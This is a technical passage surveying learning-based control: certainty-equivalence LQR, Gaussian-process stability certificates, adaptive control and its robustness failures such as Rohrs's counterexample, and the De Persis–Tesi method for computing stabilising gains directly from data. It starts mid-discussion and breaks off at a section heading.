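Predictive control can also use the error set. If |x| ≤ 2, |u| ≤ 1 and each coefficient is off by at most 0.05, the model error acts like a disturbance of at most 0.15. Schoellig and colleagues describe how robust predictive controllers tighten their limits to leave room for such a disturbance.

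### Certainty equivalence

A simpler method, *certainty equivalence*, is to solve the Riccati equation for the estimated model and use the resulting gain as if the estimate were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that once the error ε in A and B is small enough, this controller stabilises the true plant and its extra cost is at most a constant times ε². Since ε shrinks like 1/√N, the extra cost shrinks like 1/N.

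The square appears because the cost is smooth in K and has its minimum at the optimal gain, so a small error in K has no first-order effect. On the example plant with Q = R = 1, overestimating b by 0.1 raises the cost by 0.36%, and overestimating b by 0.2 raises it by 1.3%, nearly four times as much.

The theorem requires positive definite Q and R, no more inputs than states, and a controllable plant. "Small enough" is also a very strict condition. One version of the bound contains the factor 200Γ⁹, where Γ is one plus the largest of the norms of A, B, the Riccati solution and the gain. For the example plant, Γ is 2.95, and the theorem gives no guarantee unless the estimated Riccati solution is within about 0.0005 of the true one. The direct calculation above allows errors of 0.33 in both coefficients. The theorem is useful for its rate, but the small-gain test is better for checking whether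 a particular controller is safe.

Mania and colleagues acknowledge that robust synthesis guarantees stability at much larger model errors than certainty equivalence does. Dean and colleagues had already seen the difference in simulation. Their plant had three weakly coupled states, each slightly unstable on its own, and the cost weighted control effort a thousand times more heavily than the state. They repeated the identification experiment 100 times, with 60 runs of data in each, and the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the true plant in only about 80 cases. The cost weights explain much of this failure rate. For a single state with a = 1.01, the optimal closed loop is x⁺ ≈ 0.97x, which leaves room for an error of only about 0.03 in a.

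When certainty equivalence fails, the calculation gives no warning, whereas robust synthesis returns "infeasible" if the error set is too large, so the engineer knows to collect more data. When the certainty-equivalent controller did stabilise the plant, however, it often had the lower control cost. The best results came from minimising the cost on the estimated model with robust stability as a constraint. These controllers performed nearly ten times better than ones that minimised the worst-case cost bound, and they kept the stability guarantee. As the data improve, the constraint stops affecting the solution and the design becomes certainty equivalent, so an engineer doesn't really have to choose between certainty equivalence and robust synthesis.

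Mania and colleagues show that the ε² rate also holds for LQG, where sensors measure only part of the state. But the constant multiplying ε² can be enormous for fragile plants like Doyle's. The lower bound of Lee and colleagues combines how sensitive the cost is to each parameter with how precisely the data determine that parameter. Their results suggest that certainty equivalence makes close to the best possible use of a large dataset. If so, further gains come from better experiments, with inputs chosen to reveal the parameters that most affect the cost.

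### Learning during operation

Many engineers want to keep improving the model while the plant runs. Researchers measure the resulting loss of performance by the *regret*, the total extra cost over T steps compared with the optimal controller. Adding random exploration of variance v to the controller's input increases the total cost by about vT and reduces the parameter error to about 1/√(vT). If the extra cost per step from model error is proportional to that error, the best choice of v gives a regret of order T^(2/3). If it is proportional to the squared error, as with certainty equivalence, the regret is of order √T. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the regret is roughly 10,000 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. According to *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025), later work showed that certainty equivalence achieves the best possible dependence on T.

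That limit applies to the general case. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) proves regret of order log² T under a condition called *controller identifiability*. Data collected under the optimal feedback always leave some combinations of parameters undetermined, and the condition is that these combinations don't affect the optimal gain.

For the example plant, the optimal gain is −a/b = −1.2 if the objective does not penalize control effort (R = 0). Data recorded under this gain fit every plant with a = 1.2b, but all of those plants except the one with b = 0 have the same optimal gain, so the ambiguity is harmless. With Q = R = 1, the plants that fit the closed-loop data have different optimal gains, so the controller has to keep exploring to tell them apart. The paper proves a lower bound of order √T near plants where the condition fails.

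### Certifying a nonlinear plant

For a nonlinear plant, the model error varies from state to state, so two matrices can't describe it. The standard approach goes back to Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues' *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They write the plant as x⁺ = h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is a known approximate model and g is the unknown remainder, and learn g with a Gaussian process.

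A Gaussian process treats the values of an unknown function as jointly Gaussian, with a covariance (the *kernel*) that typically falls as points get farther apart. Conditioning on the measurements gives, for every state-input pair z, a mean μ(z) for the next state and a standard deviation s(z), which is small near the data and grows away from them. The key assumption is that there is a known β for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βs(z) of μ(z) for all z simultaneously. The method also needs a candidate Lyapunov function V, Lipschitz constants (bounds on how steeply the plant, the controller and V can change), and an initial controller that stabilises the plant in some small region.

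The algorithm then repeats four steps.

1. At each point x of a grid, compute the largest value V could take at the next state, given the error band. The point passes if this is below V(x) by a set margin. The margin comes from the Lipschitz constants and covers the states between grid points.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid point with V(x) ≤ c passes. This sublevel set is the certified region.
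3. Among the experiments whose next state is certain, within the band, to stay in the certified region, run the one whose outcome is most uncertain. The current controller can bring the plant back afterwards.
4. Add the measurement to the Gaussian process, which narrows the band, and update the controller.

For the tank whose model omits the cubic term, with u = −0.7x and V = x², suppose the band puts the next state between 0.30 and 0.45 when x = 0.5. The worst-case next value of V is 0.20, below the current 0.25, so the point passes if the margin is small enough. At x = 0.65, farther from the data, the band might run from 0.40 to 0.70. The worst case is then 0.49, above the current 0.42, so the point fails. The true next state is 0.60, so V falls there, but the engineer can't yet prove it. More measurements around 0.5 also narrow the band at 0.65, and the certified region can grow towards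 the true limit of 0.707.

Very close to the target, V is smaller than the margin, so the grid check can't succeed and the proof has to rely on the initial controller.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no experiment leaves the true region of attraction, which always contains the certified region. They also prove that after finitely many measurements, the algorithm has safely explored at least as much as one that starts from the same safe set and is given the one-step change in V to within a fixed accuracy. The second result needs stronger assumptions, including a bound on the size and roughness of g in a norm defined by the kernel, and the ability to reach any state in the certified region. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) had already presented a method for learning the region of attraction through experiments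 that stay inside it. The 2017 method also improves the controller.

They tested a practical version, with a small neural network as the controller, on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The prior model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one but was still inside the true region, and the pendulum never fell.

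The certificate in this experiment was weaker than the theorem's, however. The theoretical β was so conservative that it would have slowed learning, so the experiment used β = 2, which gives high confidence at each state separately but not at all states at once. The grid is also a limitation, because at 100 points per axis a pendulum needs 10,000 points and a plant with six states needs a trillion.

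### Where the data have to be

The location of the measurements matters more here than their number. In *The Impact of Data on the Stability of Learning-Based Control*, Lederer, Capone and colleagues (2020) work in continuous time and split the bound on the rate of change of V into the rate predicted by the Gaussian process mean, which should be negative, and the most that model error could add. Stability is certain wherever the predicted decrease is larger than the possible error, so how accurate the model must be depends on the state. From this condition they derive a required density of data at each state, and they call the amount by which the actual density falls short the *ρ-gap*.

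A controller can make a one-state plant follow a reference by cancelling the predicted dynamics and adding −15 times the tracking error. If the model is wrong by at most 0.3, the tracking error is certain to shrink as long as it is above 0.3/15 = 0.02. Data add nothing to the proof above that threshold, because feedback outweighs the model error, but with this gain only a better model can extend the guarantee closer to the reference.

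Lederer and colleagues simulated a two-state plant of this kind with 100 measurements. For each tenth of the run, they picked the ten measurements that best closed the ρ-gap. The mean squared tracking error was 0.00016, compared with 0.00115 when the controller used all 100, and predictions took about a tenth of the time. Discarding data can help under their theory, because extra data in one region can make the fitted functions steeper and loosen the error bound elsewhere. They don't show that this caused the improvement, though, and they measured tracking error, not the size of a certified region.

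Measures from information theory work less well for choosing data because they ignore the control task. Ten points chosen to be informative about the whole state space gave an error of 0.00132, slightly worse than the full dataset. *How Training Data Impacts Performance in Learning-based Control*, a companion paper by Lederer, Capone and colleagues (2020), makes the same criticism of earlier work. An engineer who wants a larger region of attraction should measure near its boundary, and one who wants precise tracking should measure near the reference.

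Recent work has mostly extended what such error bounds can certify. *Controller for Incremental Input-to-State Practical Stabilization of Partially Unknown systems* (2025) uses Gaussian-process error bounds to design a controller that makes trajectories from different starting states approach each other, up to a margin that allows for model error and differences in input. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) gives conditions under which a Lyapunov decrease computed on an approximate model carries over to the true dynamics. Its certificates cover a fixed learned controller. Stability while the controller is still exploring or updating is a harder problem and needs a separate analysis. The 2017 algorithm addressed that problem but required a grid and an initial safe controller.

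The learned model can also be a neural network, which handles systems with many state variables better. But Schoellig and colleagues consider reliable error estimates for neural networks an unsolved problem. Stability proofs for these models typically use a bound on how fast the network's output can change with its input, and this bound is often conservative.

### If the model has the wrong order

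All the linear error bounds above assume that the true plant is in the class of models being fitted. Suppose the example plant's actuator has a one-step delay, so that x⁺ = 1.2x + (previous input). An engineer who doesn't know this excites the plant with independent random inputs and fits x⁺ = ax + bu. The current input has no effect on the next state, so the estimates converge to a = 1.2 and b = 0. If the engineer also estimates the noise from the same fit, the error bounds shrink around these values as data accumulate. The fitted model is unstable and no controller can stabilise it, even though u = −0.7x stabilises the real plant.

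This mistake is easy to catch. With unit inputs and noise of 0.1, the fit leaves errors ten times larger than the noise, and they match the previous input exactly. The engineer can add the previous input as a second state and fit again. Checking the leftover errors for such patterns is routine in system identification.

Smaller effects are harder to find because noise can hide them. The engineer can add a margin for unmodelled dynamics to the error set, and robust synthesis will take it into account. But the engineer has to judge the size of that margin from knowledge of the plant, and the confidence level of the statistical bound doesn't cover that judgement.

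### If the error bands are too narrow

Nonlinear models have a similar problem with the choice of kernel. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1 and the engineer has one exact measurement. With the common squared-exponential kernel, the standard deviation at distance d from it is √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)), where ℓ is the *length scale*, the distance over which the function is assumed to vary. At d = 1 this gives 0.99 if ℓ = 0.5 and 0.47 if ℓ = 2, so the same data give a band about half as wide if the engineer assumes a smoother function.

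Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car driving over wavy terrain, where one stretch has no measurements. A model built from the right periodic functions predicted the missing stretch well. A Gaussian process with well-tuned settings had higher uncertainty there, as it should. With the wrong functions or kernel settings, the predictions were biased and the uncertainty bands were too narrow. A Lyapunov check can certify an unstable region if it uses the worst case within a band that is too narrow.

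Testing the bands on fresh data helps, but only where the engineer can collect data. The plant can't yet safely visit the states just outside the certified region, which matter most for extending it. Wider bands are the obvious precaution, but they shrink the certified region, which is why Berkenkamp and colleagues didn't use the theoretical β in their experiment. I give this objection more weight than the wrong-order one, because a bad kernel may be undetectable in the data collected so far.

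### If the plant is dangerous to excite

Identification requires exciting the plant, which may destroy an unstable one. With random inputs of standard deviation 1, the state of the example plant has a standard deviation of about 4 after six steps and 58 after twenty. Dean and colleagues keep their runs short and reset the state each time, which is easy in simulation but impossible with an aircraft in flight.

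Engineers usually excite the plant while a stabilising controller is running. Suppose the controller applies u = −0.7x plus random exploration, and the exploration and the noise each have a standard deviation of 0.1. The state then rarely exceeds 0.5, and after a thousand steps the typical error in both a and b is about 0.03. The exploration is essential because data recorded under the feedback alone don't identify the plant.

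This works only if a stabilising controller already exists. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest designing one from the prior model, which is often accurate near the target. The log² T regret result also assumes one, along with coarse bounds on the parameters. This is reasonable for many machines, because engineers are improving a controller that already works, but for a new unstable plant with no usable model, finding a stabilising controller is the hardest part. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* points out that adaptive LQR based on an identified model can be unstable unless the parameter estimates converge to their true values, which is why such methods inject exploration noise. It proposes stabilising the plant with an adaptive controller first and learning afterwards.

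## The case for adapting the controller while it runs

An adaptive controller can start from a gain that doesn't stabilise the plant and adjust it as measurements arrive. For some classes of plant, there is a Lyapunov proof that the closed loop will settle. This is the oldest kind of data-driven control with such proofs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces adaptive control to the aircraft autopilots of the 1950s. A fast aircraft responds differently at different speeds and altitudes, so engineers wanted gains that would adjust in flight.

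The best-known early design, the *MIT rule* of 1958, moved each gain in the direction that reduced the current squared tracking error. It could become unstable, especially when there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the gain. In the 1960s, researchers began to choose a Lyapunov function first and then pick an update rule that kept that function from increasing.

### Deriving the update rule

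Suppose the plant is ẋ = ax + u, where a is constant but unknown. If the engineer knew a, the controller u = −kx with any k > a would do. The adaptive controller uses u = −k̂x instead, and raises k̂ at the rate

dk̂/dt = γx²,

where γ > 0 sets the speed of adaptation.

The obvious candidate x²/2 is not a Lyapunov function here. It changes at the rate (a − k̂)x², which is positive as long as k̂ is below a. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois begin with this failed attempt. The remedy is to add a term for the distance between the gain and some good value k*:

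V = x²/2 + (k̂ − k*)²/(2γ).

The new term changes at the rate (k̂ − k*)x², so k̂ cancels:

dV/dt = (a − k̂)x² + (k̂ − k*)x² = (a − k*)x².

This is never positive if k* exceeds a. The controller doesn't use k*, which appears only in the proof. The update rule has the form γx² because that produces the cancellation.

Since V never rises, x and k̂ stay bounded. But dV/dt is zero wherever x = 0, whatever the gain, so the basic theorem proves stability but not convergence. Integrating dV/dt shows that the integral of x² over all time is at most V(0)/(k* − a). This finite bound doesn't by itself prove that x converges to zero, because a function with a finite integral can keep spiking, for example with a spike of height 1 and width 1/n² at each time n.

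*Barbalat's lemma* excludes such spikes. If a function's integral converges to a finite limit and the function is uniformly continuous, it goes to zero. Here x and k̂ are bounded, so ẋ is too, and x² can't change fast enough to form ever-narrower spikes. Therefore x converges to zero. (LaSalle's principle would also work for this loop, but Barbalat's lemma still applies when a changing command makes the loop time-varying.)

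### What the gain converges to

With k* = a, the formula gives dV/dt = 0, so x² + (k̂ − a)²/γ stays constant. For γ = 1, the state and the gain move along a semicircle centred on x = 0, k̂ = a. If the gain starts at zero, it ends at

a + √(a² + γx₀²).

For a = 1 and γ = 1, the gain is 2.41 from x₀ = 1 and about 2.00 from x₀ = 0.1. Both gains stabilise the plant, but neither equals a, and they differ only because the starting states differ.

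By the same formula, a state that starts at x₀ = 0.1 grows tenfold, to about 1.0, before k̂ passes a and the state starts to shrink. Raising γ to 100 limits the peak to 0.14. A second set of University of Illinois notes lists poor transient behaviour as the downside of such controllers. The Lyapunov function V doesn't rule out this growth, because V can stay constant while x grows.

Learning the plant's true parameters requires persistent excitation, meaning that the measured signals keep varying enough to determine those parameters. With persistent excitation, the estimates converge and the loop tolerates some disturbance, but a controller that holds the plant still removes the variation. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that good tracking does not require persistent excitation, so the controller can control the plant before its parameters have been identified.

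### Plants with more states

The argument extends to linear plants ẋ = Ax + bu through *model reference adaptive control*. The engineer picks a stable reference model that responds to commands r as the plant should, and uses the controller u = θᵀx + kr with adjustable θ and k. The error e is the difference between the plant's state and the model's. The Lyapunov function V is eᵀPe plus weighted squares of the parameter errors, and the update rules again cancel every term containing an unknown parameter. This leaves dV/dt = −eᵀQe, so e → 0 by Barbalat's lemma.

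The proof assumes that some fixed θ and k would make the plant match the reference model exactly, and that the engineer knows the sign of the plant's response to its input. If the sensors measure only an output, the classical proofs also assume that the engineer knows the plant's *relative degree* (its number of poles minus its number of zeros) and a bound on its order, and that all its zeros are stable.

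Adaptive control can stabilize a scalar plant even when the sign of its input gain is unknown. Nussbaum showed this in 1983, disproving a conjecture that the sign must be known. His controller gain swings between ever larger positive and negative values until the state settles, which can cause severe transients.

### Parameter drift

With a disturbance w, the system becomes ẋ = ax + u + w. The derivative of V is then (a − k*)x² + xw, which can be positive when x is small. A persistent disturbance also keeps x away from zero, so k̂ keeps growing, since dk̂/dt = γx².

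For constant w, the state soon tracks w/(k̂ − a), and (k̂ − a)³ then grows at the rate 3γw². The gain never stops rising, but it rises ever more slowly. A high gain does no harm on this plant, and the state even converges to zero, but real plants can tolerate only a limited gain. Suppose a = 1 and the input passes through two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds each that the engineer's model omits. A fixed gain then stabilises the plant only if it is between 1 and 16.2. With γ = 1 and w = 1, the adaptive gain passes 16.2 after about 20 minutes. With w = 0.1, this takes about 32 hours. Until then the state keeps shrinking, so the controller appears to be improving.

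With several parameters, the result can be *bursting*, in which long quiet periods end in sudden large errors. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the cycle for a one-state discrete-time plant. While the loop is quiet, disturbances push the gain towards the edge of stability, and the plant starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides the missing excitation, the parameters readjust, and the drift begins again. On the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, for example, oscillation would begin as the feedback gain approached 2.2.

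### Rohrs's counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the standard schemes of the time fail in this way on an ordinary-looking plant. The design treats the plant as 2/(s + 1), which is stable even without control. The real plant also contains the factor

229/(s² + 30s + 229),

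a pair of fast, well-damped poles. The controller is u = k_y·y + k_r·r, where y is the output, and the reference model is 3/(s + 3). The initial gains, k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, give a stable loop if they stay fixed. The adaptive versions behaved as follows in simulation.

| Reference r | Disturbance on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
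| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output settles, k_y drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | output settles, k_y drifts, then unstable |

The update rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and integrates the product to set a gain. If the error and the signal contain sine waves of the same frequency, the product generally has a constant part, so the gain grows steadily. The controller then multiplies this gain by the signal again and sends the plant a sine wave of growing amplitude. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant delays a sine wave by half a cycle, so the feedback reinforces the error. The loop diverged while the gains were still at values that would have kept it stable if fixed.

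At 8 radians per second, the delay is only 133°, so this reinforcement doesn't occur. But the disturbance keeps the error from vanishing, so k_y drifts. With fixed gains, the loop is stable only for k_y between about −17.0 and 0.5, and the drift eventually leaves that range. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the remaining disturbance, as in the tank calculation above, so a smaller disturbance delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

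As with Doyle's counterexample, the stability theorems are correct, but one of their assumptions is false. They require a phase lag of at most 90° at every frequency in the loop that relates parameter errors to tracking errors, and the neglected fast poles of a physical plant violate that condition. In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the 1985 version, they accepted such algorithms where a known stable backup controller or another safety net was available.

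In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Åström gave a different explanation. A constant reference can determine only one parameter, but this controller adjusts two. Since the plant's steady-state gain is 2, the output matches a constant reference whenever k_y + k_r = 0.5. The gains k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 satisfy this, but so do k_y = −20 and k_r = 20.5, which make the closed loop unstable. Disturbances push the gains along this line. Åström proposed adding a strong enough low-frequency signal to the reference, or switching adaptation off when the data are uninformative.

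Rohrs and colleagues agreed that excitation helps but did not think it solved the problem. The destabilising sine waves themselves count as excitation by the usual measure, and even with excitation the controller may tolerate only an extremely small model error. For bounded disturbances, Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the states stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance. An engineer who relies on this condition has to know how large the disturbance can be and keep exciting the plant.

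### Dead zones, leakage and projection

The alternative is to change the update rule. Each of the three standard fixes has a drawback, as the example of the tank with a = 1, γ = 1 and two unmodelled lags shows.

A *dead zone* stops adaptation while |x| is below some threshold δ. Under a constant disturbance w = 1, the gain stops rising once 1/(k̂ − 1) falls to δ. With δ = 0.1, that happens at a gain of 11, which is safe. With δ = 0.05, the gain would have to reach 21, and the loop goes unstable before then. The engineer therefore needs some idea of the disturbance when choosing δ. The guarantee is also weaker, since it only keeps the state near the target instead of making it converge, because adaptation stops inside the dead zone even if the gain there is too low.

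*Leakage*, or σ-modification, continually pulls the gain back towards zero: dk̂/dt = γx² − σk̂. With σ = 0.01 and w = 1, the gain settles at about 5.3. No prior bound on the gain is necessary, but the tank no longer converges to the target even with no disturbance at all. Whenever the state gets small, the gain leaks away until the plant becomes unstable again. The loop settles at k̂ = 1 and |x| = √(σ/γ) = 0.1. V is certain to fall only outside a bounded region around the target, which proves boundedness but not asymptotic stability. (Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such corrections to regularisation in machine learning.)

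*Projection* stops the gain at a preset limit. Suppose the engineer knows that a is at most 2. A limit of 10 is high enough to stabilise any such plant and is below 12.8, the gain at which the lags cause instability when a = 2. Without disturbances or lags, the original proof of convergence still holds if the limit exceeds a. But the engineer has to know a bound on a in advance, and if the true a were 12, the controller could never reach a stabilising gain.

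Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, make the same comparison for general schemes. Leakage is the only standard modification to the update law that works without a known bound on the parameters. A dead zone alone gives robustness only for limited starting states and disturbances. They propose a controller with a single adjustable gain, which rises only while a Lyapunov function V of the state exceeds a chosen level ε, and add nonlinear damping that grows steeply with the state. They assume nothing about the input coefficients except their sign. They prove that V eventually falls to ε or below and that the gain stays bounded, whatever the size of the disturbance and the unknown parameters.

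However, the theorem does not guarantee exact convergence in general. It also requires the disturbance and the unknown terms to act where the input does, so that an ideal controller could cancel them. It doesn't cover unmodelled lags, so on the two-lag tank, demanding very small errors could still push the gain past its stable range.

### Later answers to Rohrs

Most early answers to Rohrs's counterexample held only near an operating point or relied on excitation. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that projection keeps a one-state adaptive loop bounded from every starting state and for any bounded reference. Their proof covers a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes those in Rohrs's counterexample.

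Their main condition is that the loop is stable when the gain is fixed at the projection limit, for every plant parameter in the known range. If the error becomes large, adaptation drives the gain to that limit within a short, bounded time. The loop then behaves almost like a stable linear system, which keeps the error bounded. For Rohrs's plant scaled to unit gain, with its slow pole known only to lie between −1 and 1, any limit between about 4 and 26 satisfies the condition. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a similar argument for linear plants with several measured states.

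These results show how to avoid Rohrs's instability, but adaptation alone does not prevent it. The engineer also needs to know enough about the fast dynamics, from a model or from tests, to be sure that the gain limit is safe. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the errors stay bounded, and they may be large and may not converge.

### Adding learned components

Adaptive controllers for nonlinear plants have used neural networks since around 1990, and most have adjusted only the output layer. The network is then linear in the adjustable weights, so the cancellation in V works as before. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) describes newer schemes that adapt every layer during operation. Their proofs replace the network with its first-order expansion in the weights, which leaves an error proportional to the square of the distance from the ideal weights. The ideal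 weights may not be unique, since different weights can represent the same function.

*Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (Patil, 2026) extends Lyapunov-based adaptation to networks trained on whole predicted trajectories. The training gradient equals a positive semidefinite matrix times the weight error, plus a bounded perturbation. In simulations with noisy velocity measurements, the method had the lowest median prediction error on three of four systems. But the stability guarantee covers only the weights, not the closed loop. It assumes that the plant's trajectory is already bounded, which another controller has to ensure. The weight update uses both projection and leakage, and without excitation the proof bounds the weights no more tightly than projection already does.

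A larger network doesn't necessarily make stability easier to guarantee. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability if the unmodelled part of the dynamics grows no faster than a small constant times the size of the recent outputs and inputs. A wider or deeper network can make the unmodelled part smaller, but the network's output can also change more steeply with its inputs, which lowers the amount of model error allowed in the proof. How these two effects balance is an open problem.

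Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) point out in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* that replacing one stabilising neural controller with another during operation can itself destabilise the plant. For example, the stable loop from the first section, x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂, converges on its own, and so does its mirror image, in which x₁ and x₂ trade places. But alternating the two multiplies some states by about 4.5 every two steps. Saccani and colleagues limit how much each controller can amplify its input, and they let a new controller take over only on a schedule or when the state meets a condition. The loop then stays stable after any number of updates, even if training for an update stopped early.

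Adaptation helps most when the plant moves far from its nominal behaviour. *MetaTune* (2026) trains a policy that adjusts a quadrotor's controller and disturbance estimator in flight, and compares it with well-tuned fixed gains in a hardware-in-the-loop simulator. At high speed with the strongest disturbances, the adaptive version reduced tracking error by about 40%. At 2 metres per second, the fixed gains did about as well, and sometimes slightly better.

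## The case for computing the controller directly from data

An adaptive controller finds its gain while the plant is running, and the plant may move far from the target in the meantime. Direct data-driven methods find a fixed gain beforehand. The engineer runs a short experiment, uses the recorded data to form a linear matrix inequality, and gets both a gain and a Lyapunov function from the solution. For a linear plant without noise, this inequality is the model-based one with recorded data in place of the model matrices A and B.

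### The De Persis–Tesi formula

De Persis and Tesi start with a plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu whose A and B are unknown. They collect T samples of the input, state and next state in the matrices U, X and X⁺, so X⁺ = AX + BU. They assume that U and X satisfy the rank condition.

Under this condition, weighted sums of the samples can produce any combination of state and input. So for any gain K there is a matrix G, with T rows and n columns, that satisfies

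XG = I  and  UG = K.

The first column of G, for example, combines the samples into a single one with state (1, 0, …, 0) and the input that K would apply there. Multiplying X⁺ = AX + BU by G gives

X⁺G = A(XG) + B(UG) = A + BK.

This is the closed loop, written without A or B. Now take the model-based Lyapunov inequality. K is stabilising exactly when some P ≻ 0 satisfies

(A + BK)P(A + BK)ᵀ − P ≺ 0.

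Replacing A + BK with X⁺G turns this into

X⁺G P Gᵀ(X⁺)ᵀ − P ≺ 0.

The unknowns G and P multiply each other, as K and P did in the model-based case, and the remedy is the same. Define Θ = GP. Then XΘ = P, and GPGᵀ = ΘP⁻¹Θᵀ, so the inequality becomes

X⁺Θ (XΘ)⁻¹ (X⁺Θ)ᵀ − XΘ ≺ 0.

By the Schur complement, this holds with XΘ ≻ 0 exactly when

[XΘ, X⁺Θ; (X⁺Θ)ᵀ, XΘ] ≻ 0,

which is linear in Θ. Since UΘ = KP, the gain is

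K = UΘ(XΘ)⁻¹,

and the Lyapunov function is V = xᵀ(XΘ)⁻¹x. Each term of the model-based inequality has a counterpart in the data:

| Model-based | From data |
|---|---|
| P | XΘ |
| Y = KP | UΘ |
| AP + BY | X⁺Θ |

De Persis and Tesi also prove the converse: every stabilising gain comes from some Θ that satisfies the inequality.

For the example plant, U = [0  −1], X = [1  1.2] and X⁺ = [1.2  0.44]. If Θ has entries θ₁ and θ₂, the inequality reduces to θ₁ + 1.2θ₂ > |1.2θ₁ + 0.44θ₂|. The weights from the first section, θ₁ = 0.16 and θ₂ = 0.7, satisfy it because the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5. The gain is K = −0.7/1 = −0.7, and the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x.

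If we fix XΘ = 1 and let θ₂ vary, the inequality reduces to |1.2 − θ₂| < 1. Since K = −θ₂, the gain K can be anything between −2.2 and −0.2, the same range we got from the model.

An engineer can also use the recording to check a gain without trying it on the plant. For K = −3, the weights are −2.6 and 3, which give X⁺G = −3.12 + 1.32 = −1.8, so the closed loop would diverge.

De Persis and Tesi tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with four states and two inputs, which is unstable without control. Fifteen samples with random inputs were enough to compute a stabilising gain. They also derived a version that minimises a quadratic cost. On the same reactor, it returned the same gain as solving the Riccati equation with A and B known.

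The experiment can be a problem if the plant is unstable. De Persis and Tesi point out that the required number of samples is known in advance, so an engineer can work out how long the plant has to run without control. For large or very unstable plants, they suggest recording data under an existing stabilising controller, as in system identification.

### When the data do not identify the plant

A direct method that relies on the rank condition needs data from which an engineer could also compute A and B. Proving stability can take less information, as the recording made under u = −0.7x in the first section showed, and even a single sample can be enough. Suppose the example plant starts at x = 1, the engineer applies u = −1, and the next state is 0.2. Any plant with a − b = 0.2 fits this sample, including (1.2, 1), (0.2, 0) and (−5, −5.2). With K = −1, all of these plants follow x⁺ = 0.2x,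 which is stable.

Van Waarde and colleagues call data *informative for stabilisation* if a single gain stabilises every system consistent with the data. They prove that the De Persis–Tesi inequality is an exact test for this property, even when the rank condition fails. In the one-sample example, Θ is a single number, and setting Θ = 1 makes the matrix in the inequality [1, 0.2; 0.2, 1], which is positive definite. The formula then gives K = −1.

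The proof uses the fact that, when the data are noise-free, a gain that stabilises every plant consistent with them gives all those plants the same closed loop. Let F be the closed loop of one consistent plant and F + F₀ that of another. The data impose linear equations on A and B, so adding any multiple α of the difference between the two plants to the first gives another consistent plant, with closed loop F + αF₀. The gain stabilises every consistent plant, so F + αF₀ must be stable for every α. With one state, this requires F₀ = 0.

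With more states, the argument so far shows only that F₀ is nilpotent, meaning that some power of it is zero. Van Waarde and colleagues then multiply the difference between the two plants by F₀ᵀ, which gives another difference consistent with the data. By the same argument, F₀ᵀF₀ is nilpotent, and since it is also symmetric, it must be zero, which implies that F₀ = 0.

The recording therefore has to determine the closed loop, but not necessarily the plant. In matrix terms, X must have full row rank and a right inverse X† that makes X⁺X† stable. The gain is then K = UX†.

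One of their examples has two states and one input:

A = [1.5, 0; 1, 0.5],  B = [1; 0].

Identifying this plant takes at least three samples, and a persistently exciting input of the order given in the first section takes at least five. Van Waarde and colleagues use two. The state goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then to (−0.25, 1), with u = −1 at both steps. K = [−1  −0.5] is the only gain that can be proved stabilising from these data, and the eigenvalues of the resulting loop have magnitude 0.87. One plant consistent with the data has B = 0 and is stable without control, while the true plant is unstable. The engineer can't tell from the data which plant is real, but the same gain stabilises both.

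Learning part of the model exactly doesn't necessarily help in finding a stabilising controller. Suppose a one-state plant, x⁺ = ax + bu, starts at x = 0 and moves to 1 under u = 1. The engineer now knows that b = 1, but a could be anything. Each plant consistent with the data has a stabilising gain K for the controller u = Kx, but no single gain stabilises them all. A plant with a = 1 needs K between −2 and 0, and one with a = −1 needs K between 0 and 2. A sample at x = 1 can prove that a gain is stabilising without determining a or b.

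Since X needs full row rank, a plant with n states requires at least n samples. *Data-Driven Stabilization Using Prior Knowledge on Stabilizability and Controllability* (2025) studies what changes if the engineer knows something about the plant beforehand. Suppose the one-state plant starts at 0 and stays there under u = 1. Then b = 0 and a is unknown, so the recording alone is not enough to tell whether the plant is stable. But if the engineer knows that some gain stabilises the plant, they can conclude that |a| is below 1, because the input has no effect when b = 0. Leaving the input at zero is then enough to stabilise the plant.

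### The set of plants consistent with noisy data

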